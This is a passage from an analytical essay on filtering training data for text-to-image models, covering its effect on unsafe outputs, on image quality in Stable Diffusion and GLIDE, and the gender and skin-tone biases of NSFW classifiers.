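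The choice of text encoder made more difference than filtering. The filtered model scored 14.7% with CLIP in place of the usual encoder, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to ignore unsafe meanings. That drop of about 5 points is larger than the drop from filtering with any of the three encoders. A model with SafeCLIP and unfiltered data (13.0%) was safer than one with the usual encoder and filtered data (16.6%).

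That still leaves 9.6%, and Friedrich and colleagues think the most likely source is composition, meaning that the model combines harmless things it has learned into a harmful picture. A safety classifier checks each image separately, so it will pass a photograph of a man lying down, one of a kitchen knife and one of spilled red paint. A user can then prompt the model to put all three in one picture.

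Image models certainly can combine things in this way. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The models saw four of the eight combinations and learned to draw the others. A combination comes out right only if every part does, so the chances multiply. In a simplified version of their argument, if a model has probability p of learning any one part at each training step, then its probability of having learned all n parts after t steps is

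(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If three parts each have a 50% chance of being in place, the chance that all three are is only 12.5%. If each has a 90% chance, it rises to 73%. The ability to combine parts therefore tends to appear late and rather suddenly.

Okawa and colleagues were hopeful about filtering because their models could not vary a feature until it had appeared in enough training pictures, about ten in the case of colour. They concluded that a filter needn't be perfect if it gets a harmful concept below some critical number of pictures. This is reasonable for a concept that a model has to learn from pictures of it, but it doesn't help when the concept's parts are all common and harmless.

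More recent work shows the limits of composition. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues found that models trained on three quarters of the possible pairings of colour and shape drew every remaining pairing correctly. The same kind of model did badly when a request went outside the range it had seen. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, it could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27. These were simple synthetic shapes, but experiments with portrait photographs also found limits. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, and found that success depended partly on how completely the labels described each training picture.

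The difference between recombining training content and going beyond it might explain why filtering has more effect on some categories than others. A model can assemble a violent scene from people, objects and red liquid, all of which remain in the data after filtering. Explicit anatomy is harder to assemble from pictures of clothed people, so removing nudes has more effect.

The case for composition in *No Safe Dose* still rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, and some of the paper's results don't fit it well. If the model were combining parts, a larger or better-trained model should do it better. But tripling the model's size left the filtered rate almost unchanged, at 16.3%, and the rate fell steadily as training went on. A direct test would remove one of the harmless parts and check whether the harmful combination disappeared, as Creţu and colleagues attempted with images of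 children.

Errors by the judge probably contribute as well. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were still poor, LlavaGuard labeled about a third of the filtered model's output unsafe. The rate was nearly identical for the unfiltered model, so unsafe training images can't have been the reason. The judge was apparently reacting to malformed pictures. The low rate on harmless prompts shows that the finished models rarely trigger such errors in general, but a malformed picture generated from an adversarial prompt might still do so. If false alarms made up 5 percentage points of both models' adversarial rates, filtering would really have cut the rate by about 25% instead of 20%. People would have to look at the pictures to settle this.

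In a further test, the team gave the filtered model 256 of its prompts and generated 16 pictures for each. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but more than 40% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, so someone who wants a harmful picture can improve their chances by trying repeatedly.

### What later training undoes

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images that all four classifiers had rated safe, and every model became less safe. At full scale, the filtered model's unsafe rate rose most, by 8.7 points (from 16.6% to 25.3%), while the unfiltered model's rose by 6 points (from 20.6% to 26.6%).

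The filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered collection shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The filtered copies varied so much from run to run that a 1.3-point difference could easily be chance. This comparison is more relevant than the one the paper emphasises, in which the filtered model stayed ahead of the most contaminated one, which ended at 32.2%.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, so the judge was more likely to detect unsafe content. The original fine-tuning went through the small dataset about 1,600 times, and the same schedule ruined the SafeCLIP model's pictures and caused false alarms. But a much shorter schedule produced the same 8.7-point rise in the ordinary model, so damaged pictures are probably not the main cause of the rise. Under the short schedule, the SafeCLIP model rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%, still well below the ordinary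 model.

A step that most developers take anyway removed most of the benefit of filtering, at least on this measure, even though nobody trained the model on anything harmful. This counts against the argument that filtering is the durable safeguard for open-weight models.

### The record of released models

Earlier studies of Stable Diffusion seemed to show filtering working rather better. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested three successive versions on 1,334 prompts, mostly sexual. The average share of unsafe pictures fell by nearly a third, from 20.9% in version 1.5, whose training data Stability AI hadn't filtered for NSFW content, to 14.4% in the filtered version 2.1. It fell again to 11.3% in the next version, SDXL.

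The versions also differ in their text encoders, and Stability AI did not disclose how it filtered the data for SDXL, so the decline can't all be attributed to filtering. The measurement was also crude. Wu and colleagues chose their safety classifier because it matched human labels 80% of the time, but 85% of the labelled pictures were safe, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have matched more often. However, a second classifier showed the same downward trend.

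Their inspection of the images is more informative, and it agrees with the later experiment. Only sexual content declined, while violent, disturbing, hateful and political images stayed at similar levels. Version 2.1 was less likely to respond to crude sexual words, but it still produced nudes when a prompt included the name of an artist known for them, even if the prompt also included "with clothes". The filter had evidently left enough nudity in the data, perhaps in paintings, for the model to associate nudity with certain artists' names.

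*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models with prompts for sexual, violent and personally sensitive images. On average, only 35.5% of the pictures were safe. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3, was the safest at 55%, and the fine-tuned versions that users shared on Civitai were generally less safe than those on Hugging Face, a more general platform for AI models. When asked for naked men, the models often cropped the picture at the waist, and in 12% of cases they drew female genitals. Schneider and Hagendorff suspect that the training data contained far more female nudity. If so, the models filled a gap in their training data with anatomy they had learned from other images.

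Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe output rate rose by about 6 points a year, although these two studies might have suggested that newer models would keep getting safer. Nudity stayed flat, while hateful content and self-harm rose fastest.

The studies used different prompts and judges, so their levels aren't comparable, but their trends may be compatible. Wu and colleagues tested mostly sexual prompts on models from a company that had started to filter sexual images. Across the industry, developers seem to have limited nudity but done little about other categories, and their models have become better at drawing whatever users describe. Friedrich and colleagues offer roughly this explanation but can't confirm it because most of the developers haven't disclosed what they removed.

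## Whether filtering makes the pictures worse

Much of the belief that safety filters make pictures worse goes back to Stable Diffusion 2. Stability AI trained version 2.0, released in November 2022, on strictly filtered data, and users complained about how it drew people. In December the company relaxed the filter and reported that people looked better. Researchers call the loss of useful ability to a safety measure an alignment tax. The improvement suggests that the strict filter caused such a loss, but Stability AI changed several other things at the same time. The controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss, but it tested a much lighter filter and used scores that could easily miss worse pictures of a few subjects.

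### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI largely agreed with the complaints. In its announcement of version 2.1, the company wrote that the NSFW filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. It also said the new dataset had improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. Version 2.1 used a relaxed filter that flagged fewer harmless images, and the company reported better anatomy and hands.

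According to the official model cards, Stability AI relaxed the filter in version 2.1 by raising the maximum punsafe score from 0.1 to 0.98. It had trained the high-resolution model of version 2.0 for about 1.69 million steps, all at the 0.1 threshold. It then trained that model for another 55,000 steps at 0.1 and 155,000 steps at 0.98, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*. A lower-resolution model got 220,000 extra steps at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

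A threshold of 0.98 removes very little, since it keeps even an image that the classifier rates 97% likely to be unsafe. At 0.5 the classifier flagged only 2.9% of LAION's English-language images, so at 0.98 it must flag fewer still. Stability AI nevertheless wrote that the relaxed filter "still stripped out adult content". Microsoft's online catalogue copy of the model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives both thresholds in its summary but only 0.1 in its paragraph on training data, so readers can easily mistake version 2.1 for a strictly filtered model. The late training stage at 0.98 may help explain why Wu and colleagues could still get nudes from version 2.1 by naming certain artists.

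The one strength of comparing versions 2.0 and 2.1 is that both use the same text encoder. But Stability AI said that 2.1 had more data, more training and a less restrictive filter. The additional 210,000 steps lengthened the training by about an eighth, and that alone might have improved the pictures. To isolate the filter's effect, the company would have had to train another copy of 2.0 for the same extra steps at the old threshold. Stability AI's announcement contains sample pictures instead of measurements, and the company wanted to win back unhappy users.

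Relaxing the filter also brought back both actual nudes and pictures of clothed people that the classifier had wrongly flagged. So even if the filter caused the bad anatomy, the case doesn't show whether the model needed nudes or just more pictures of people. Stability AI blames false positives and a shortage of people, which favours the second possibility.

The warning in the version 2.0 model card that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly" can be dismissed as evidence that the filter made the pictures worse. The same warning appears word for word in the card for version 2.1, although the company had changed the filter by then.

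### What the new text encoder changed

Comparisons between versions 2.0 and 1.5 are harder to interpret because Stability AI also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, an open alternative from LAION. Mostaque blamed this change when artists' names stopped working in prompts. He told users that OpenAI's encoder had been trained on data with many celebrities and artists, and that LAION's data had few, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has not published its data, so outsiders can't check his claim about it directly.

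In *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, O'Connor (2022) tested the versions with the same prompts and starting noise. The results mostly support Mostaque's claim about artists. Version 2.0 was much worse than 1.5 at imitating Greg Rutkowski, a game artist whose name was popular in prompts, and version 2.1, which relaxed the NSFW filter, still fell short of 1.5. If the filter had caused the problem, relaxing it should have helped more.

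The results for celebrities are more mixed. Version 2.0 drew Keanu Reeves about as well as 1.5 did, but it had trouble placing celebrities in more elaborate scenes. One picture meant to show Robert Downey Jr. looked more like Steve Carell. Version 2.1, which has the same encoder as 2.0, drew Downey recognisably, so the encoder can't have been the whole reason for the earlier failures.

Version 2.0 also did worse than 1.5 on the prompt "infinity pool", which doesn't ask for any people. Its pictures improved a lot, and more than 1.5's did, when O'Connor added a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid, such as "blurry" and "bad anatomy". So some of what users took for lost ability was a change in how they had to write prompts. O'Connor generated only three or four pictures per prompt and acknowledges that the tests weren't rigorous. They can't measure the filter's effect, but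 they show that users were reacting to several changes at once.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

The distorted bodies in images generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 2024 are well documented, but users who blamed a filter were guessing. To test their explanation, they would have needed a second version of the model, trained the same way on unfiltered data, which they had no means of producing.

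Distorted bodies are also poor evidence that pictures are missing from the training data. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that image models often fail at simple things one would expect to be common in the data, such as hands with five fingers and objects in groups of four. NSFW filters are not designed to remove hands, and most photographs of hands are safe for work. A model can therefore get bodies wrong for reasons unrelated to filtering, so the distortions in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are compatible with the users' explanation but only weak evidence for it.

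### A model trained without pictures of people

The clearest loss of ability comes from a much more drastic filter. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) wanted to release a small version of OpenAI's image model that people couldn't use for deepfakes, so they tried to remove every picture of a person from several hundred million images. They labelled several thousand images by hand, trained a classifier on CLIP's numerical descriptions of them, and set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. They then checked the classifier on another 1,024 images and found no people in the ones it had passed.

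The resulting model had 300 million parameters, and none of the team's adversarial prompts produced a recognisable human. The full-sized GLIDE, trained on different data without this filter, could draw people. Removing nearly all examples of a subject from the training data can evidently leave a model unable to draw it. The filtered model regained some of this ability when the team guided it towards the prompt with a publicly available CLIP model trained on unfiltered data. It then drew some face-like objects and recognisable expressions.

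The filtered model also did worse on a few subjects that had nothing to do with people. Compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, it drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less faithfully, and it was worse at unusual combinations such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Nichol and colleagues suspect that its smaller dataset caused this. But the two models learned from largely different images, so the filter may not be the reason.

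OpenAI later ran a fairer comparison while preparing DALL·E 2. It trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the data without the violent and sexual images. A careful comparison of how the two models drew people could have largely settled the argument about anatomy. The company reported that the filtered model produced less explicit content and that filtering changed which people appeared in its pictures, but its account doesn't compare the quality of the pictures.

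### Experiments that found no loss

OpenAI did compare quality after removing near-copies from the training data, rather than filtering it for safety. The predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, almost all of them simple graphics with many near-copies in the data. The company searched for groups of similar images and kept one from each, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. It worried that this would hurt the model, because near-copies can differ in useful ways. Pictures of the same clock at different times might help a model learn to draw the time. So the company trained one model on all the data and another on the reduced set, and human raters slightly preferred the second.

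A model can thus lose a large part of its training data without getting worse, so the number of images a safety filter removes is a poor guide to the damage. But deduplication keeps at least one image from every group of duplicates, whereas a safety filter chooses images by what they show and can therefore remove most of the examples of a subject.

Friedrich and colleagues tested a safety filter under controlled conditions. They used each model to generate pictures for 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They then computed FID, along with CLIPScore, which estimates how well each picture matches its caption, and ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like it. They repeated the comparison with three text encoders.

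| Text encoder | Training data | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | Filtered | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| T5-Gemma | Unfiltered | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| CLIP | Filtered | 29.2 | 0.258 | −1.492 |
| CLIP | Unfiltered | 29.3 | 0.260 | −1.487 |
| SafeCLIP | Filtered | 29.0 | 0.252 | −1.480 |
| SafeCLIP | Unfiltered | 28.9 | 0.253 | −1.476 |

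Filtering changed FID by at most 0.2, and not always in the same direction. ImageReward was lower with filtered data in all three pairs, but only by 0.035 in the first and 0.005 or less in the others. Switching the text encoder from T5-Gemma to CLIP lowered ImageReward by nearly 0.3. Friedrich and colleagues think this reflects a difference in style more than quality. Still, the encoder affected the scores far more than the filter did, which fits the view that the new encoder caused much of the change between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0.

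This is good evidence that a light filter does no general damage. It is much weaker evidence about strict filters, because the team published no quality scores for its own stricter filter. The evidence is also limited because the training images were AI-generated, and a filter may remove a different mix of pictures from ordinary web data.

### Why average scores can miss a loss

The same experiment shows that these scores can change little even when most of the training data is removed. A model trained on a random 100,000 images instead of about 8 million had a slightly better FID on the COCO captions than the model trained on the full set (26.5 against 27.9), and its CLIPScore was only slightly worse (0.256 against 0.260). On the team's own, mostly adversarial prompts, FID rose modestly, from 40.3 to 44.0. Another measure, which compares the two sets of pictures using a newer image-recognition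 model called DINO, almost doubled on those prompts, from 36.4 to 71.1. The team takes this as a sign that the pictures had become less varied. Since the usual scores barely changed when 99% of the images were removed, their stability after a 1% cut is weak evidence that filtering does no harm.

FID is insensitive partly because of how it summarises the pictures. An image-recognition network turns every real and every generated picture into a list of numbers, or features. The calculation then uses only the mean μ of each set's features and their covariance Σ, a table of how the features vary together. With r for the real pictures and g for the generated ones,

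FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where Tr means the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. Suppose a model draws everything perfectly except one subject, which makes up 1% of the pictures, and that the errors shift the features of those pictures by an average distance d. The overall mean then moves by d/100, so the first term is only d²/10,000. The second term may pick up some of the damage, but nothing in the result shows which subject went wrong.

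CLIPScore and ImageReward score each picture separately, but researchers usually report the average over all prompts, which shrinks a loss that affects only some subjects in proportion to their share of the prompts. The drop of 0.035 in ImageReward may well be chance. It could also be a drop of 0.35 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, in which case filtering would affect those prompts more than changing the encoder does on average. Readers can't tell which from the published averages, and everyday captions probably include few of the scenes that a nudity filter affects most.

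CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how similar a picture is to its caption, can also disagree with human judges. Nichol and colleagues compared two methods of steering a model towards its prompt. The method that used CLIP itself raised CLIP's score more, but people preferred the other method's pictures, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption. The team suspected that the first method was exploiting flaws in CLIP. The score may also miss errors in anatomy, since a picture of a woman with three arms may still match the caption "a woman lying on the grass" quite well.

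Bohacek and colleagues developed a more detailed test. They trained a network to break images down into 32,000 visual concepts, then compared how strongly each concept appears in real photographs and in pictures a model generates from the same captions. Each concept gets a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two match, below 0.1 means the model largely leaves the concept out, and above 0.9 means it greatly overuses it. They tested four models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and found that models largely left out bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and overused palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

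Comparing two models in this way, with only their filters differing, would be far more informative than another FID score. Human judges would still need to check anatomy, because a model can draw arms as often as it should but attach them in the wrong places.

### How skill depends on the number of examples

Without such a test, research on how many examples a model needs gives a rough idea of which subjects a filter would harm. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts, such as types of animal, object and activity, and counted how many training images showed each one and also named it in the caption. They then compared these counts with how well 34 models recognised or drew the concepts. Performance rose by roughly equal amounts each time the number of examples multiplied by ten. If n is the number of examples and a and b are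 constants, then

skill = a + b log₁₀(n).

If a filter keeps a share s of a concept's images, the formula predicts a loss in skill of b log₁₀(1/s), where b is the skill a model gains from ten times as many images of the concept. The predicted loss doesn't depend on how many images there were before filtering. The table gives it as a share of b.

| Share of a concept's images removed | Predicted loss, as a share of b |
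|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 2.00 |

Removing a few percent of a concept's images should hardly matter, and even halving them lowers quality by less than a third of b. The damage becomes large when a filter removes nearly all of them. If a filter removes 5% of the whole dataset, how unevenly the removals fall therefore matters much more than the overall percentage. Every subject loses very little if the removals are spread evenly, but if they include 90% of the pictures of one subject, the model's pictures of that subject get worse while its average quality scores barely change.

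The rule is better established for recognising images than for generating them. Udandarao and colleagues found a somewhat weaker trend in image generators, which they attribute to the high frequency of most concepts in the test prompts, and the human ratings they took from an earlier benchmark were inconsistent. They therefore ran a small study, asking Stable Diffusion 1.4 for headshots of 360 public figures and having six volunteers compare the results with reference photographs. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of captions that named the person.

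They also tested three generators on 25 common and 25 rare subjects. For each generated picture, they searched a gallery of real photographs for the closest match and checked whether that photograph showed the right subject. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 11 points lower on the rare subjects, and the newer SDXL scored 13 points lower. But the rare subjects may be harder for reasons other than rarity. Many on the team's list are particular bird species or aircraft models, which would be difficult to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

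The threshold that Verma and colleagues found for faces and art styles suggests that removing images can have a more sudden effect. A celebrity with 90,000 training images could lose half of them with little effect, while one with 400 might drop below the threshold and become unrecognisable. Their threshold estimate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is probably somewhat too high, because they counted images in all of LAION-5B, while Stability AI trained the model on a filtered part of it. The two studies disagree about whether a model's skill grows steadily or suddenly with more images, but either way, rare subjects can lose the fewest images before the model depicts them less well.

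Researchers still treat rarity as a major cause of failure. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes bad pictures of things like a cheerleading toad to it. Toads and cheerleaders are both common enough, and only the combination is rare, so counting each concept separately would miss the problem. Udandarao and colleagues studied concepts one at a time and left combinations to future work. Bodies raise the same problem, because pictures of people are plentiful in almost any web dataset, but pictures of a particular pose, from a particular angle, with much of the body visible, may not be.

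### Which filters carry a tax

Deduplication doesn't seem to make the pictures worse, and an accurate filter that removes about 1% of the data probably does little damage outside the subjects it targets. A filter that removes a whole subject, as GLIDE's did with people, does serious damage. When that subject is nudity, the model also gets worse at harmless uses such as life drawing and medical illustration. A more accurate classifier can prevent this only if the developer decides to keep those pictures.

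The strict thresholds Stability AI used for version 2.0 probably made the model's pictures of people worse. The company said so itself, even though this hurt its reputation somewhat, and removing many pictures of people from the training data should have some effect. But Stability AI never published how many it removed, and going by the formula, losing even half the pictures of people would probably do only moderate harm to ordinary portraits. The damage should be greater for uncommon scenes that a nudity classifier is likely to flag, such as wrestling, childbirth or someone lying on a beach, though no experiment has yet measured this.

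The anatomy argument therefore gives developers reason to avoid filters that discard many harmless pictures of people, but the evidence doesn't show that a model needs pornography, or even nudes, to draw a clothed person properly.

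## Whose harmless images the classifiers remove

Safety classifiers tend to flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. The most detailed evidence is an audit by Leu and colleagues, which included the LAION classifier that Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion 2. On one collection of web photographs, that classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.66% of the pictures of men. Other classifiers show smaller gaps, and some newer ones flag pictures of men more often, so a developer's choice of classifier affects whose harmless images are removed.

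### The audit of three classifiers

Leu and colleagues ran three classifiers on photographs that they treated as harmless, so every flag counted as an error. They took 11,106 photographs from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a dataset collected automatically from the web, and 11,628 from COCO. Human annotators had already labelled the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in both sets, and their apparent age in GCC. The team kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label, such as all women. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures without people.

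Besides the LAION classifier, they tested the safety checker from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares a picture with 17 undisclosed concepts, and an older network that sorts pictures into five classes, including pornography. The table gives the share of harmless pictures that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | No people | GCC women | GCC men | COCO women | COCO men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
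| LAION classifier | 0.01% | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 checker | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.25% | 1.24% |
| Five-class network | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |

All three classifiers made more errors on images of women than on images of men. The safety checker's gap on COCO was negligible, but the LAION classifier's error rate on GCC was 28 times as high for women as for men. Yet the LAION classifier was the most accurate of the three on pictures without people, making only one mistake, so a developer who tested it mainly on landscapes and products would think it was excellent.

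The published GCC figures are slightly inconsistent, unlike the COCO figures. The LAION classifier's rates for women and men imply about 795 wrongly flagged pictures, but the paper gives a total of 834. If all the remaining pictures showed men, the men's rate would be 1.2%, and the women's rate would still be 15 times as high.

GCC is probably the better guide to training data, since it was also collected from across the web. Leu and colleagues think its looser collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble NSFW content, so some of the "harmless" ones may be borderline. A rough check suggests the GCC rates are plausible for LAION's data, though perhaps a little high. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found people large enough to label in 29% of the dataset's images. If the classifier wrongly flagged 7.5% of those, as it did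 for GCC overall, it would flag about 2.1% of the whole dataset. That is a little below LAION's own figure of 2.9%, which includes real pornography and comes from a stricter cut-off.

### Skin tone and age

In GCC, the LAION classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of pictures of darker-skinned people. In COCO, the rates were 2.4% and 1.2%. The other two classifiers also wrongly flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often. On this evidence, filtering would slightly raise the share of darker-skinned people in a dataset.

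Leu and colleagues advise caution because the two sets contain about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. That makes the figures for darker skin less precise, but the gap in GCC is too large to be chance. The lighter-skinned group might also include more women, which is a more serious problem. To explain the whole gap in GCC, women would have to make up only about 7% of the darker-skinned pictures and 43% of the lighter-skinned ones, which seems unlikely. The audit doesn't report gender and skin tone together, so the contribution of each is unclear.

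The paper's text and table are inconsistent about children. The text lists the LAION classifier as one of the two that misjudged children most often, but in the table it flagged young adults about ten times as often as children.

| Apparent age (GCC) | Pictures | LAION classifier | Stable Diffusion 1.5 checker | Five-class network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child (0–14) | 745 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
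| Young (15–29) | 2,535 | 12.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Adult (30–64) | 2,980 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Senior (65 and over) | 223 | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |

The table is more reliable, because its percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures in each age group. For example, the LAION classifier flagged 1.2% of the pictures of children, which is 9 out of 745. Many of the pictures of children that the three classifiers flagged showed babies who were naked or wearing only nappies.

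The rate for children depends heavily on the classifier. The safety checker flagged children more often than any other age group, while most of the people the LAION classifier misjudged were aged 15 to 29. Most of that group were probably women, given the LAION classifier's record on gender, but the audit doesn't break the age groups down by gender.

### What in the picture triggers a flag

The flagged pictures of women mostly showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera. Far fewer pictures of men were flagged, and many of those showed men who looked feminine or didn't conform to gender norms.

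To find out which part of a picture mattered, Leu and colleagues covered random regions of it and measured how the score changed. With the LAION classifier, the region that affected the score most was nearly always a face, usually a woman's. Exposed skin seemed to matter less. In one photograph, a woman stood beside a man who was showing much more skin, and the classifier still responded mainly to her face.

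The other two classifiers made different mistakes. The five-class network, which the team examined with another method, responded to women's faces, hands and people eating. The safety checker flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble something on its list of concepts. These observations come from looking through examples, so they don't show how often each trigger caused a mistake.

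If the LAION classifier relied on faces, that would explain why it did so badly on fully dressed women. It may have learned to do so if most of the pornography in its training examples showed women and the safe pictures were more mixed, because a woman's face would then have helped it identify pornography. Adding many ordinary portraits of women to the safe examples might correct this without making the classifier more permissive about nudity.

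### What the errors do to a dataset

Suppose a developer has a million harmless pictures of women and a million of men, and filters them with the LAION classifier.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50.0% |
| After filtering, at the GCC rates | 814,700 | 993,400 | 45.1% |
| After filtering, at the COCO rates | 948,800 | 992,000 | 48.9% |

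At the GCC rates, the filter wrongly removes about 192,000 pictures, and 97% of them show women. If w is the women's share before filtering, and f_w and f_m are the false positive rates for women and men, then

women's share after filtering = w(1 − f_w) / [w(1 − f_w) + (1 − w)(1 − f_m)].

Filtering would widen an existing imbalance in LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues found that about 42% of the people pictured in it looked like men and 35% like women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Women therefore made up about 45% of those with a clear label. Filtering at the GCC rates would lower that share to about 41%, and at the COCO rates to 44%.

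These estimates use the audit's threshold of 0.7, while Stability AI used a much stricter 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Any picture that scores above 0.7 also scores above 0.1, so the stricter filter must wrongly remove at least 18.5% of the women in a set like GCC, and probably more. The GCC photographs had an average score of 0.106. Those that scored 0.7 or lower must have averaged between about 0.03 and 0.06, so quite a few could score above 0.1.

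The audit doesn't show whether the stricter threshold also worsens the imbalance, since it would wrongly remove more images of men too. If it hypothetically removed 40% of harmless images of women and 5% of those of men, an evenly balanced dataset would end up with 39% women. If it removed 40% of both, the balance wouldn't change. The relaxed threshold of 0.98 in version 2.1 would have wrongly removed fewer images of both groups than the audit found.

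### Nude art and "raciness"

People who want models to learn anatomy from paintings and life drawings need a filter that can tell art from pornography. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested whether three public classifiers could do this, using 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

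| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was mostly just more permissive. NudeNet did much better on WikiArt, passing 92% of the nudes while catching nearly all the pornography. The censored works are a harder test than art in general because each had already got its artist into trouble with a platform.

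Riccio and colleagues count all artistic nudity as safe, whereas a developer who wants no nudity at all would call the same removals correct.

Two of the classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of female nudes and 5.5% of male nudes, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged the two at about the same rate overall, but it flagged half of the female nudes from before 1800. All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt pictures, 93% of which showed a woman, partly because the collection has about four times as many female nudes as male ones.

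The team got better results from a method that uses text as well as the image. A developer could try a similar method with the captions of training images, although web captions are often poor.

Commercial tools have also rated women as more sexual than men. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these services score how sexually suggestive a picture is. Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a score of 96% and two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a medical photograph of a breast examination as explicitly sexual, with 82% confidence.

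In the most informative test, Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, was photographed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's tool scored the picture below 22%. When he put on a bra and changed nothing else, the score rose to 97%, even though the bra covered more of his chest. The score was 99% when the bra was held beside him. The tool was evidently reacting to the bra and not to how much of his body was visible.

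Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The Guardian's report contains no figures from Microsoft that would allow a comparison. The journalists' examples show that the tool made some bad mistakes, but they don't refute Crampton's claim about averages, because the journalists chose which photographs to test and didn't calculate error rates.

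Such mistakes can spread from one classifier to another. OpenAI used raciness scores from a Microsoft service to correct the training labels for the classifier that checks DALL·E 3's finished pictures. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no decisions unreliable, so its staff reviewed 1,024 images by hand and chose a different cut-off. A new cut-off changes how many pictures are labelled "racy", but doesn't necessarily stop the score from favouring men.

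### Newer classifiers

In 2026, researchers repeated the gender comparison on the annotated GCC photographs with vision-language models, which take written instructions about a picture and can explain their decisions. Two of the models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. The models also differed a lot in overall strictness. Being able to reason about a picture didn't reliably reduce the bias, though the explanations make it easier to see why a model rejected a picture.

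The mixed results suggest that much of the gap comes from the classifiers. If women's pictures in GCC were more revealing, every classifier would probably flag women more often. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because a classifier with a broader definition of harm might reject pictures of men for other reasons, such as weapons.

Modern classifiers need to be tested for differences by gender as much as old ones do. Developers who switch to a model that is stricter with men might even overcorrect.

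### A quality filter with a similar effect

The quality filter that Hong and colleagues audited also changes who appears in a dataset. It keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to CLIP. They ran it on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool and used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the gender of about 11,000 people who appeared alone in a picture.

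There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. From equally large starting groups, the filter would keep about 87 female faces for every 100 male ones. The corresponding number for the LAION safety classifier is 82 at the GCC rates and 96 at the COCO rates, so a filter that doesn't target nudity can distort the gender balance about as much as one that does.

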